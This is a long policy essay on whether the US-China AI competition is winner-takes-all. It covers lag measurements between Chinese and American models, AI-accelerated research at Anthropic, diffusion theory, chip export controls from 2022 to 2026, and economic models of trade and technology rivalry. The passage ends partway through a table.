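The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke it. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told his colleagues that people were calling R1 AI's "Sputnik moment". On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly \$600 billion in market value. In July the White House published an AI Action Plan that began by saying that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI.

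Trump's advisers disagreed about what winning meant. Sriram Krishnan, one of his AI advisers, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", while Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. By Sacks's definition, countries are competing for market share, and a country can lose some of it without suffering an irreversible loss.

Anthropic cites the AI race in favour of tighter chip controls, while Nvidia cites it in favour of looser ones. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

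*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how officials and ordinary enthusiasts in the United States and China reacted to DeepSeek. The company had trained R1 on H800 chips, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. US officials saw gaps in the export controls and wanted to tighten them, while Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, saw a failed blockade. Americans on Reddit discussed Nvidia's share price. Engineers on Zhihu, a Chinese discussion site, cheered DeepSeek but noted that it still depended on Nvidia's software.

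Liu and Widder argue that talk of a race justifies spending and restrictions, which officials then cite as proof that there is a race. This describes the two governments well, since each took the same chip as evidence for what it already believed. But people who post about AI on Reddit and Zhihu are a small and unusual part of the public. A belief that reinforces itself can also still be true, as the belief in a nuclear arms race was.

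### The argument for winner takes all

The full argument has three steps:

1. AI speeds up AI research, so a small lead grows.
2. A large lead brings military and economic dominance.
3. The leader can make its dominance permanent.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, argues that a lab with more compute can run more experiments and so find more ways to improve its models, which then help to build their successors. It also argues that when a model gains a new military ability, such as coordinating a swarm of drones, the government that controls it can use that ability "in weeks, not years". Finally, according to the paper, authoritarian rule has always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and AI may remove that need.

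The paper describes two versions of 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese labs from copying its models. It leads by 12 to 24 months, so China can't match a 2028 American model until 2029 or 2030. Talent, customers and allies go to the leader, which widens the lead. In the other version, Chinese models are only a few months behind, China puts them to use faster, and its hackers have broken into American infrastructure.

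In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, imagines a data centre that works like a country of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million assigned to military strategy, 10 million to weapons research, and so on. He suggests that a nation three years behind such a country might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If AI also makes repression permanent, he argues, it is even more important that the strongest countries are democracies.

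Neither text treats AI as strictly zero-sum. Anthropic rejects the word "race" because it suggests a finish line. Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and the benefits of AI, and the whole world might eventually join. Countries that accepted the coalition's terms would gain, but a lead that widens by itself is close to winner-takes-all, at least for the countries outside.

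Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. Its three main proposals are to tighten chip controls, punish distillation and promote American AI abroad, and each would probably help its sales. That does not refute the argument, but it is a reason to look for someone who has made it without standing to profit.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued in *Superintelligence* (2014), before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, that the first project to build superhuman AI could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination. In his account, whether any project gains one depends on how long the leap to superhuman AI takes compared with the gap between the first project and the second. If rivals are months apart, a leap that takes a week is over for the first project before the second begins, whereas several projects would go through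 a ten-year leap at the same time. Bostrom did not recommend racing, and he thought a race would make the builders careless.

*Two Loops* (2026) is a staff paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. It makes the milder claim that the contest will shape the balance of power "for decades", which is well short of permanent control.

### Whether the lead is growing

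Bostrom's test depends on the size of the gap between rivals and the speed of progress. Several groups measure the gap as the time since an American model first matched the current score of the best Chinese or open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025. It also reports that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months. This comparison is slightly different, although the leading open-weight models are now Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap for individual models, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) does the same for hacking skill.

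| What the source compared | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese and best American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight and best closed models, since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3, when its weights came out | 95 days | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 | 64 days | Raschka |
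| Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on hacking tests | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

The gap widened by 29 days in November because no better open-weight model appeared in those 29 days. Nationality and openness should also be considered separately. On 3 December, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the frontier and about three months behind the best Chinese open-weight model.

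Other measures make the countries look closer. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed", because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March. A percentage gap in test scores is hard to interpret, though. In December, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored only about 8% below the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, but the leading public American model had been scoring higher than Kimi's level for three months.

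AI's contribution to AI research is now large enough to measure. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining unreleased models, staffing, compute and surveys. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when other labs' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

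AI speeds up AI research, but a lead grows only if the leader speeds up more than the follower. Suppose the leader starts with a lead worth four months of progress at the old pace, then works twice as fast for a year.

| The follower's pace | Lead after a year, in months of progress at the old pace | Time since the leader was at the follower's level |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 16 | 8 months |
| 1.5 times as fast | 10 | 5 months |
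| Twice as fast | 4 | 2 months |

The last row shows that a follower can seem to be catching up when it isn't. Its lag halves from four months to two, but the difference in ability stays the same.

In December 2025 the best American model was about 9 points ahead of the best Chinese one on Epoch AI's index. Since then, the gap between closed and open-weight models has averaged 8 points, although the lag has fallen from seven months to four. By this rough comparison, the American lead in ability has changed little, and Chinese labs have sped up about as much as American ones.

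These figures cover only models that the public can use. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026 before anything similar was on sale, so the true lead at such moments is longer. China's pace also depends partly on distillation, smuggled chips and the use of American models, which tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate from what Chinese labs could do with their own chips, talent and data. If Washington could cut off these outside sources, the gap might widen, though nobody knows by how much. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that distillation does not fully explain Chinese progress, since American researchers recognise real innovations in Chinese labs' papers.

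### Who keeps the money

Even a steady lead may not earn much for long. Altman wrote in February 2025 that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and prices have fallen at roughly that pace since. At that rate, the price of a given level of AI falls by nearly half in 93 days, the time by which Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the frontier.

Open-weight models add to the pressure because any company with enough chips can run them and compete on price. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, said in the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) that American companies privately tell him they are uncomfortable with Chinese models but use them anyway, because the models cost 5% as much and are good enough for the work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could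 do many of the coding tasks that had brought Anthropic more than \$65 billion in annualised revenue. They added that the leading labs' profit margins could collapse if such models stay close enough to the frontier.

That revenue also shows that many customers pay a lot for the newest model, even when they could buy an older equivalent for a fraction of the price. A programmer whose time costs \$100 an hour may happily spend another \$10 to avoid one mistake. American labs therefore earn rents, but they have to release a better model every few months to keep earning them.

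In this market, the lost profits are an absolute loss to American shareholders and a relative loss to the American AI industry. The market is neither zero-sum nor winner-takes-all, because buyers gain from lower prices and a new entrant can take customers from the leader within a year. That could change if customers became locked in. A hospital that has built its records system around one company's model may keep using it long after a better one appears, which is why Sacks cares whose technology the world uses.

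### Ding and the spread of useful technologies

A country's prosperity depends much more on how the rest of its economy uses AI than on the companies that build it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argued that some countries overtook others in past industrial revolutions because of diffusion, the spread of new technology through the economy. The usual account credits their dominance of new industries and the rents that come with it. A general-purpose technology such as electricity has little effect on national income until thousands of ordinary firms have rebuilt their work around it, which takes decades. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but American factories did not get half of their mechanical power from electric motors until about 1920.

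Before the First World War, Germany made more than 80% of the world's synthetic dyes and led in chemistry, the most scientific industry of the time, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American industry, and to schools that trained many competent mechanical engineers. Ding also cites Japan in the 1980s, which led in memory chips and consumer electronics, as American officials had feared. But the United States trained more software engineers and used computers in more industries, and Japan never overtook it.

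People often cite Ding's theory as a reason to think China is winning, because Beijing puts so much emphasis on using AI. But Ding concluded in 2023 that China was much better at inventing technologies than at spreading them. More recent figures are mixed. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a Microsoft estimate from November 2025 that 26.3% of working-age Americans and 15.4% of working-age Chinese used AI. A McKinsey survey found companies in the two regions about level. China had more than five times as many factory robots as America in 2024, while American firms are far ahead in cloud computing, which makes AI easier to adopt. Some of America's adoption also relies on Chinese open-weight models, so each country's adoption figures partly reflect the other's inventions.

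The theory rests on only three industrial revolutions, so other explanations are hard to rule out. It is also limited to economic power over decades, and an office can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, much faster than a factory could be rewired for electric motors.

For broad productivity, then, AI is best described as positive-sum. If Chinese factories use AI better than American ones, Americans lose relative to China, and they could also lose in absolute terms if their terms of trade worsen, as in Samuelson's example. In either case, Americans can still use AI themselves.

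### Two countries with different aims

The American and Chinese governments may want different things from AI. In the Brookings podcast, Chan described Chinese officials as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they expect AI to transform manufacturing, health care and schools, and care less about building a machine that is smarter than people. AI+, China's main AI programme, does not mention AGI, according to Transformer, and the country's economic planners compare AI to the steam engine and electricity. Companies' spending plans differ too. Chan told Congress that the four largest American data-centre owners planned to spend \$650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend \$53 billion over three years.

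Chinese labs' aims are hard to tell apart from their constraints. They have fewer chips and less capital, so betting everything on AGI would make little sense for them now, and they might want it more if they could afford it. In the same podcast, Edelman thought that thinking in terms of a race was more deeply rooted in China than in America. Aims also matter less when one model serves many purposes, since a model trained to fix a factory's software can also be used to look for flaws in someone else's.

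Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, predicts "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity" in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026). He expects American firms, which control about 70% of the world's AI compute against roughly 10% for Chinese firms, to keep the lead in the most advanced services. He expects Chinese firms to spread cheaper models around the world and put AI into machines and factories. Kahl and Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation had argued earlier, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, that the United States and China are in at least five races, including innovation, military use and use in the economy.

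Kahl's forecast assumes that a lead in one of these races doesn't carry over to the others. Anthropic's argument assumes that it does, because a good enough model could design better robots, chips and weapons as well as better models. The evidence so far favors Kahl, since America's lead in models has not given it a lead in robots, though Anthropic's claim is about models that do not exist yet.

### What self-improvement would have to do

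For fast self-improvement to defeat the diffusion argument, progress would first have to keep accelerating. Jones's equation for ideas gives a condition. Suppose AI systems do the research, and each improvement in their ability $A$ increases the amount of research effort, so that $L = cA^{\beta}$, where $c$ and $\beta$ are constants. The growth rate becomes

$$g = \delta c^{\lambda} A^{\lambda\beta + \phi - 1}$$

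Growth speeds up as long as the exponent is above zero. With the values that fit American data, $\lambda = 1$ and $\phi = -2$, this requires $\beta$ to be above 3, so doubling ability would have to increase research effort more than eightfold. But those values describe the whole economy. If ideas in AI do not become harder to find ($\phi = 0$), research effort would only have to slightly more than double.

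METR's results suggest that the exponent is now positive at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, and METR found no obvious bottleneck in the coming year. After that, chips are the most likely bottleneck. Anthropic argues for chip controls on the grounds that better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute. A million AI researchers sharing one data centre would spend much of their time waiting to run experiments.

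The leader would also have to keep the acceleration to itself. Anthropic complains that Chinese labs use American models to speed up their own research, so selling a model helps competitors catch up. To pull far ahead, a lab might have to protect its model weights from spies and stop selling its best model, losing the revenue that pays for its chips.

Finally, the resulting AI would have to get around the slow work of adoption. It might do much of that work itself, since a system that can write software, train staff and redesign a production line could replace many of the engineers in Ding's account. But it would still face building permits, power shortages and people who do not want to change. Amodei accepts this for medicine, where drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through regulators, and he worries that AI's discoveries will overload the system. If new drugs have to wait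 that long, a country that invents more of them than its rival may not be much healthier for years.

Adoption matters least for weapons, because a single agency could use one model to break into computers without help from hospitals, factories or regulators.

### Armies and cyberattacks

The American lead is longest in hacking. In July 2026 the US and British governments' AI testing institutes examined Kimi K3's hacking skill. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the best American models. One of the tests gave a model a known flaw and asked it to develop a complete attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A July score is weak evidence about December, but Barry's estimate of six to seven months is also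 well above the general gap.

Six months can be a long time in computer security, because a country that found thousands of flaws in its rival's power grid could use them before the rival knew they existed. But the same skill helps defenders. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox web browser used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Each repair protected Chinese as well as American users, and removed a flaw that a later Chinese model might have found.

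In cyber conflict, as in war, falling behind a rival matters even if a country's own capabilities have not declined. If the rival then breaks into its systems, the country is worse off in absolute terms too. The race for AI is winner-takes-all only if the leader can use a six-month lead to do something the follower cannot undo, such as disabling the follower's AI labs.

Physical weapons take longer because they have to be manufactured. A model can design a drone in minutes, but building 100,000 of them takes factories and robots, and China has more of both. Amodei's comparison of Marines and swordsmen described a three-year gap in AI. The public gap in December 2026 was about three months, and even Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028 has a lead of only one to two years.

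The nearest historical test is the atomic bomb, which only the United States had from 1945 to 1949. In those four years, the United States prevented neither communist rule in Eastern Europe nor the first Soviet bomb. It had few bombs at first, and threatening to use them against a recent ally was politically difficult. A leader in AI might face fewer such limits, since it could copy its best system as many times as its chips allowed and act in secret.

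Permanent dominance over other countries would also require a way around their nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* accepts that superhuman cyberattacks might provide one, but reaches the opposite conclusion to Anthropic's. Chinese planners who believed that the United States was about to get such a system would have to choose between permanent subordination and an attack on American data centres or chip factories. They would have to act before the system was finished, when nobody could know whether it would work. Both countries could then suffer an absolute loss because of a belief that the winner takes all, even if it was wrong.

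Permanent repression at home does not depend on which country leads in AI. A government can watch its own citizens with a model that is six months or two years old. An American lead might limit what the Chinese government could do to other countries, but it would not by itself protect anyone in China, where the police already have models good enough to read private messages.

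## Chip export controls, 2022 to December 2026

Governments can keep chips inside their borders more easily than AI techniques. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and all of them depend on American designs, software or machinery. Since October 2022, the United States has used this dependence to limit China's access to compute, mostly through export controls, which are legal limits on selling goods or technology to certain foreign buyers.

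A month before the first rules, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. It had previously aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in important technologies. Under the new policy, the government has to count Chinese progress in chips as a loss unless American progress at least matches it.

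### From the first rules to the diffusion rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes export controls, issued the first rules on 7 October 2022. American companies now needed a licence to sell China the best AI chips or the machines for making them. BIS said China was using such chips to develop nuclear and other weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens.

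The rules restricted a chip only if it was fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower data links. DeepSeek trained R1 on the H800. In October 2023 BIS closed this gap by removing the data-link test. The main test became a processing score, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the number of bits in each operation. Data-centre chips that scored 4,800 or more needed a licence, so Nvidia designed the H20 to score about half that.

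| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Data read from memory per second | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 3.35 terabytes | Restricted since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 3.35 terabytes | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 terabytes | Halted in April 2025, allowed again in July |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 terabytes | Case by case since January 2026 |

The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's score but reads from memory faster. Memory speed matters when a trained model answers questions, because the chip rereads the model's parameters for every few characters of output. The H20 was therefore poor for training models but quite good for running them. Reasoning models, which write at length before they answer, made the H20 more valuable a year after BIS set the limit.

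In January 2025, its last week in office, the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world through the AI Diffusion Rule. Under the rule, 18 close allies could buy chips freely, China and other adversaries could buy almost none, and most other countries faced caps. The rule also covered the weights of the most capable closed models. Officials wanted to stop China from getting chips through third countries and to keep most frontier training in the United States and allied countries. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

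BIS kept its controls on China and, in the same week, warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world might break American law. It softened the wording after China's Commerce Ministry protested. A Chinese trade expert quoted in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert* concluded that Washington wanted to reduce demand for Chinese AI as well as China's supply of chips.

Controls also grew during the Cold War, when Western countries restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), this expansion weakened enforcement and tempted members to defect, and the Soviet Union still got key technologies. The chip controls have grown in the same way, because each gap that BIS closes makes the next one more profitable. But CoCom's members had to agree with one another, while the United States has so far been able to act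 alone because nearly every advanced chip depends on some American technology.

### The H20, the H200 and the 25% payment

In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, telling the company that the chips might end up in Chinese supercomputers. It reversed the decision three months later, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that America should sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips to China. Chinese regulators then questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it.

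In December 2025 Trump went further by saying Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States. He argued this would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) dates the rule that followed to January 2026. Under it, BIS reviews applications to sell the H200 and similar chips case by case. The rule left out Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and capped a company's sales of a chip to China at half its US sales of that chip.

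The payment is hard to reconcile with the purpose of export controls. American law allows them only for genuine national security concerns, according to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, although governments increasingly negotiate them as part of trade deals. A payment to the Treasury does not reduce any danger that an H200 in China poses to Americans. Trump presented the payment as income. An economist might instead defend it as a tax on risk, like a tax on pollution, but the rate should then depend on the size of the risk.

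The sales brought in less income than either side might have expected. Nvidia sold \$2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter, so 25% of the proceeds would be \$600 million. Nvidia then stopped shipping the chips, although Washington still allowed the sales, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported in November.

### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

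Chinese companies that could not buy restricted chips could still rent them abroad. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* explains that firms such as Megaspeed International filled data centres in Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, companies anywhere need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies.

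The threshold is a combined processing score of 12 million, equal to about 760 H200s. Data centres that work together count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work between buildings. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule formally removes most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights.

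The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that Chinese companies should not be able to get round existing limits through data centres in third countries. Unusually, its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of blocking action for months. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former State Department official, read the press release as a sign that Commerce had resisted to the end.

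In December 2026, Washington was willing to consider sales of H200s for use in China while restricting the rental of the same chips in Malaysia. One possible defence is that the government knows who has the chips when it licenses a sale. Nvidia has since promised to make the companies that rent out its chips check who and where their users are, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). On 3 December, senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling.

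### China's own controls

China has responded by restricting exports of materials that American industry needs. In 2023 it began to require licences to export gallium and germanium, which are used in chips and sensors, and graphite, which is used in batteries. In December 2024, a day after BIS restricted exports of the fast memory used in AI chips, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. According to *No Love Lost* (2026), China had never before aimed such a restriction at the United States alone, or imposed one in direct response to American limits on technology.

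Rare earths gave China more leverage. It refines about 90% of the world's supply, and the strongest magnets in electric motors, missiles and fighter jets contain them. In April 2025, in response to Trump's tariffs, it began requiring licences to export seven of them, and within weeks a magnet shortage made Ford close a Chicago factory for several days. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. The United States had long claimed the same kind of power over foreign goods that contain American technology.

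That announcement followed an American rule that extended existing restrictions to firms at least half owned by companies on BIS's lists. After Trump and Xi Jinping met later in October, each government suspended its new rule for a year. Washington has since extended its suspension to 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). China also restricts exports of industrial know-how and has begun to worry about losing its own technological lead. Trivium China's *Rethinking technology export controls* (2026) describes work by leading state scientists on how to choose which technologies to keep at home.

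### Amodei's case for controls

Many people took DeepSeek's R1 as a sign that the controls had failed. Dario Amodei disagreed in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that training costs fall every year, but labs spend the savings on better models, so demand for chips keeps rising. He expected AI that is better than almost all people at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he expected building it to require millions of chips.

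American companies would have those chips, but Amodei considered it uncertain whether Chinese companies would too. If Chinese companies did get them, he feared that China would put more of its talent and money into military uses and, with its larger industrial base, take a commanding lead. If they did not, he thought the United States and its allies would be ahead for a while and might make the lead last by using AI to build better AI.

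Amodei did not want to deny China the benefits of AI for science, medicine or quality of life. He wrote, "The goal is to prevent them from gaining military dominance." In Senate testimony in December 2025, Anthropic again argued for protecting the American advantage in compute.

As the essay predicted, American companies went on to buy millions of chips. But capability has depended less on compute than Amodei's argument requires. Chinese labs with a fraction of the compute have stayed within months of the leaders, partly by learning from American models. In 2024, however, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips, which gives Amodei's argument some support.

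### Lost sales

Huang has argued for years that America gains more by selling chips to China than by withholding them. He says every sale there funds American research, keeps Chinese developers on American technology, and takes a customer from Huawei.

The New York Fed economist Matteo Crosignani and colleagues studied American companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls. These suppliers and their shareholders lost in absolute terms. The suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% on average, a total loss of roughly \$130 billion in market value. Bank lending to them, their profits and their employment also declined, and they did not find new customers quickly.

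The effect on research is harder to see. Nvidia had about \$17 billion in sales from China in its 2025 financial year and spent about 10% of its total revenue on research. At that rate, losing all of its Chinese sales would have cut its research budget by \$1.7 billion. But that budget rose from \$7.3 billion in the year the controls began to \$12.9 billion two years later, because demand elsewhere grew rapidly. Manufacturers have struggled to keep up with that demand, so a chip that Nvidia cannot sell in China may go to a buyer in another country.

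Companies lose more when they have no other customers waiting to buy. The leading American makers of chip-making machines got roughly 40% of their revenue from China in 2024. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the new rule on rented chips has already delayed or cancelled \$12.58 billion of business for cloud companies.

### Whether controls make China invent more

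The best evidence on substitution comes from an older control, the 2007 US restriction on exports to China of products with both civilian and military uses. BIS had proposed to cover 77 categories of goods but dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only the goods BIS dropped.

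The affected firms' imports of restricted goods from the United States fell by almost 90%, and their imports of these goods from all countries fell by 55%, so suppliers in other countries replaced only part of the loss. The firms' research spending rose by 49% and their patent applications by 41%. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods more than quadrupled their applications for patents related to those goods. The increases grew over several years, which suggests more than a short-term search for replacements.

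The comparison has weaknesses. BIS chose which goods to drop partly by their military value and by how easily China could buy them elsewhere, so the two groups of firms may have differed in other ways. Filing a patent application is also much easier than developing a working product, and China subsidised patenting in those years. Substitutes for advanced AI chips are probably harder to develop than most of what the 2007 rule covered, because only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and it has never sold them to China.

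Chinese output of AI chips reflects that difficulty. The head of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire, who favours controls, estimated that the total processing power of Huawei's output would equal about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia was growing faster. Huang has said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to zero, but Huawei could not necessarily replace that supply. China met part of the shortfall through stockpiles, rented data centres and smuggling. SemiAnalysis estimates that smuggling has brought more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips into China, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

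It is also unclear how much American sales would now slow China's switch to domestic chips. The Chinese government set up a chip fund worth about \$47 billion in 2024 and discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 when the US government allowed them. A Chinese company that can buy Nvidia chips will spend less on Huawei's, but its government has already decided to replace Nvidia. In a review of research on multinational companies, Alfaro finds that controls redirect innovation and prompt new supply chains, with uncertain net effects.

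China faces the same problem with rare earths, and either country's controls may be strongest at the start. When China cut its export quotas in 2010, companies elsewhere found other supplies and invented ways to use less, according to research that Liu and colleagues cite.

### Military and civilian uses of the same chip

Amodei's distinction between military dominance and medicine is clear as a goal but hard to write into a rule. BIS has tried to separate the two uses by naming military buyers, but those buyers can use a front company or rent chips from a civilian company. It has also tried to separate them by chip speed, but a military planner and a hospital may want the same chip.

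Limiting the quantity of chips works better, at least for training. A university department might need a few dozen chips and a frontier lab tens of thousands, so the November 2026 threshold of about 760 H200s does not affect the department. But economic growth also takes large numbers of chips. If hundreds of millions of Chinese workers use AI every day, running their models may take more compute than training them did. A limit tight enough to constrain the best military models would also restrict these workers' use of AI.

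Many military uses of AI need little compute. In 2024 Chinese researchers with links to the army described a military intelligence tool built from a small version of Meta's Llama, which could run on a handful of ordinary chips. Export controls do little to prevent such tools. They matter more for the few military uses that depend on having the newest and largest model, most clearly hacking.

Chinese people could still benefit from AI that other countries develop. They can buy a new drug or read the paper that describes it without owning any chips. This is the best defence of Amodei's distinction, since it relies on ideas being nonrival. The defence is weaker for AI services themselves. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and in September 2025 it also barred Chinese-controlled companies in other countries from using it. A Chinese hospital that wants an AI assistant therefore needs a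 Chinese model and chips to run it on.

### What three economic models recommend

The studies of China's growth took its inventions as given and examined their effects on other countries. In three newer models, the home government can influence what its rival invents.

*Technological Rivalry and Optimal Dynamic Policy in an Open Economy* (Bai, Jin and Lu, 2025) starts from Hicks's point that a rival's progress helps a country in the goods it imports and hurts it in the goods it exports. In the model, researchers work on whatever is most profitable, so a government can redirect them by putting higher tariffs on foreign goods in the industries where its own exports are strong. Foreign firms then sell less, research in those industries pays less, and some researchers move to industries whose products the home country imports.

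The home country gains from steering its rival. Because the market outcome is already efficient, nobody can gain unless someone else loses, so this gain leaves the rival worse off. If the rival retaliates, both countries end up worse off than under free trade.

Bai, Jin and Lu apply this to chips. In their model, if America and China both sell chips to the rest of the world, each should raise its tariffs on the other's chips. Each should also tax the rest of the world's textiles more heavily. This helps its rival sell textiles, which draws the rival's researchers away from chips. The model leaves out the spread of ideas between countries, so neither country in it loses useful knowledge when the other's research slows.

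Bai, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Trade Policy with International Technology Diffusion*, add that missing piece. In their model, firms learn from the products on sale in their own country. The amount that buyers learn from one foreign country is

$$\alpha\,\pi^{1-\rho}\,T^{\rho}$$

where $T$ is the foreign country's stock of knowledge, $\pi$ is its share of the buyers' market, $\alpha$ is the rate at which the buyers have new ideas, and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the importance of learning from others. If $\rho$ is one half and the foreign country's market share drops from 4% to 1%, the buyers learn half as much. They don't lose three quarters, because the foreign country's best products are the last to leave the market.

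In this model, foreign learning makes a country's imports cheaper and gives its firms better products to learn from, but it also takes customers from its exporters. If the benefit is larger, and if exports teach foreigners more than their own products would, the government should tax exports less. The economists fitted the model to 20 economies and found that the best American policy lowers export taxes so that other countries learn more. Most other countries still lose, because the policy also includes import tariffs that raise American wages and make American goods more expensive abroad. The model has only one industry, so it gives no basis for treating chips differently from cars.

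*Trade War and Technology Rivalry* (Ma, Wang and Zhu, 2025) models firms that learn through trade and adjust their research according to how profitable it is. In this model, when the United States restricts exports to China, Chinese firms see fewer American products and learn less. They also face less competition at home, which makes their own research more profitable. Research becomes less profitable for American firms because their market is smaller.

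Ma and colleagues estimated the strength of the learning effect from patent citations, which show who used whose ideas. Trade and learning can each cause the other, so they looked for changes in trade that learning had not caused, such as those from better aircraft, which made it cheaper to trade with distant countries. They found that knowledge flows are proportional to trade raised to the power of about 0.31, so if trade in a product halves, the flow of knowledge falls by about 19% ($0.5^{0.31} \approx 0.81$).

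To check the model, Ma and colleagues simulated the opening of trade between 1996 and 2007. In the simulation, Chinese industries that faced more imports did less research but advanced faster, which agrees with earlier studies of Chinese firms. They then modeled the export controls as an American tax of 30% or 100% on exports to China in six industries with military uses.

| Effect of the controls | 30% tax | 100% tax |
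|---|---|---|
| China's real income | −0.39% | −0.82% |
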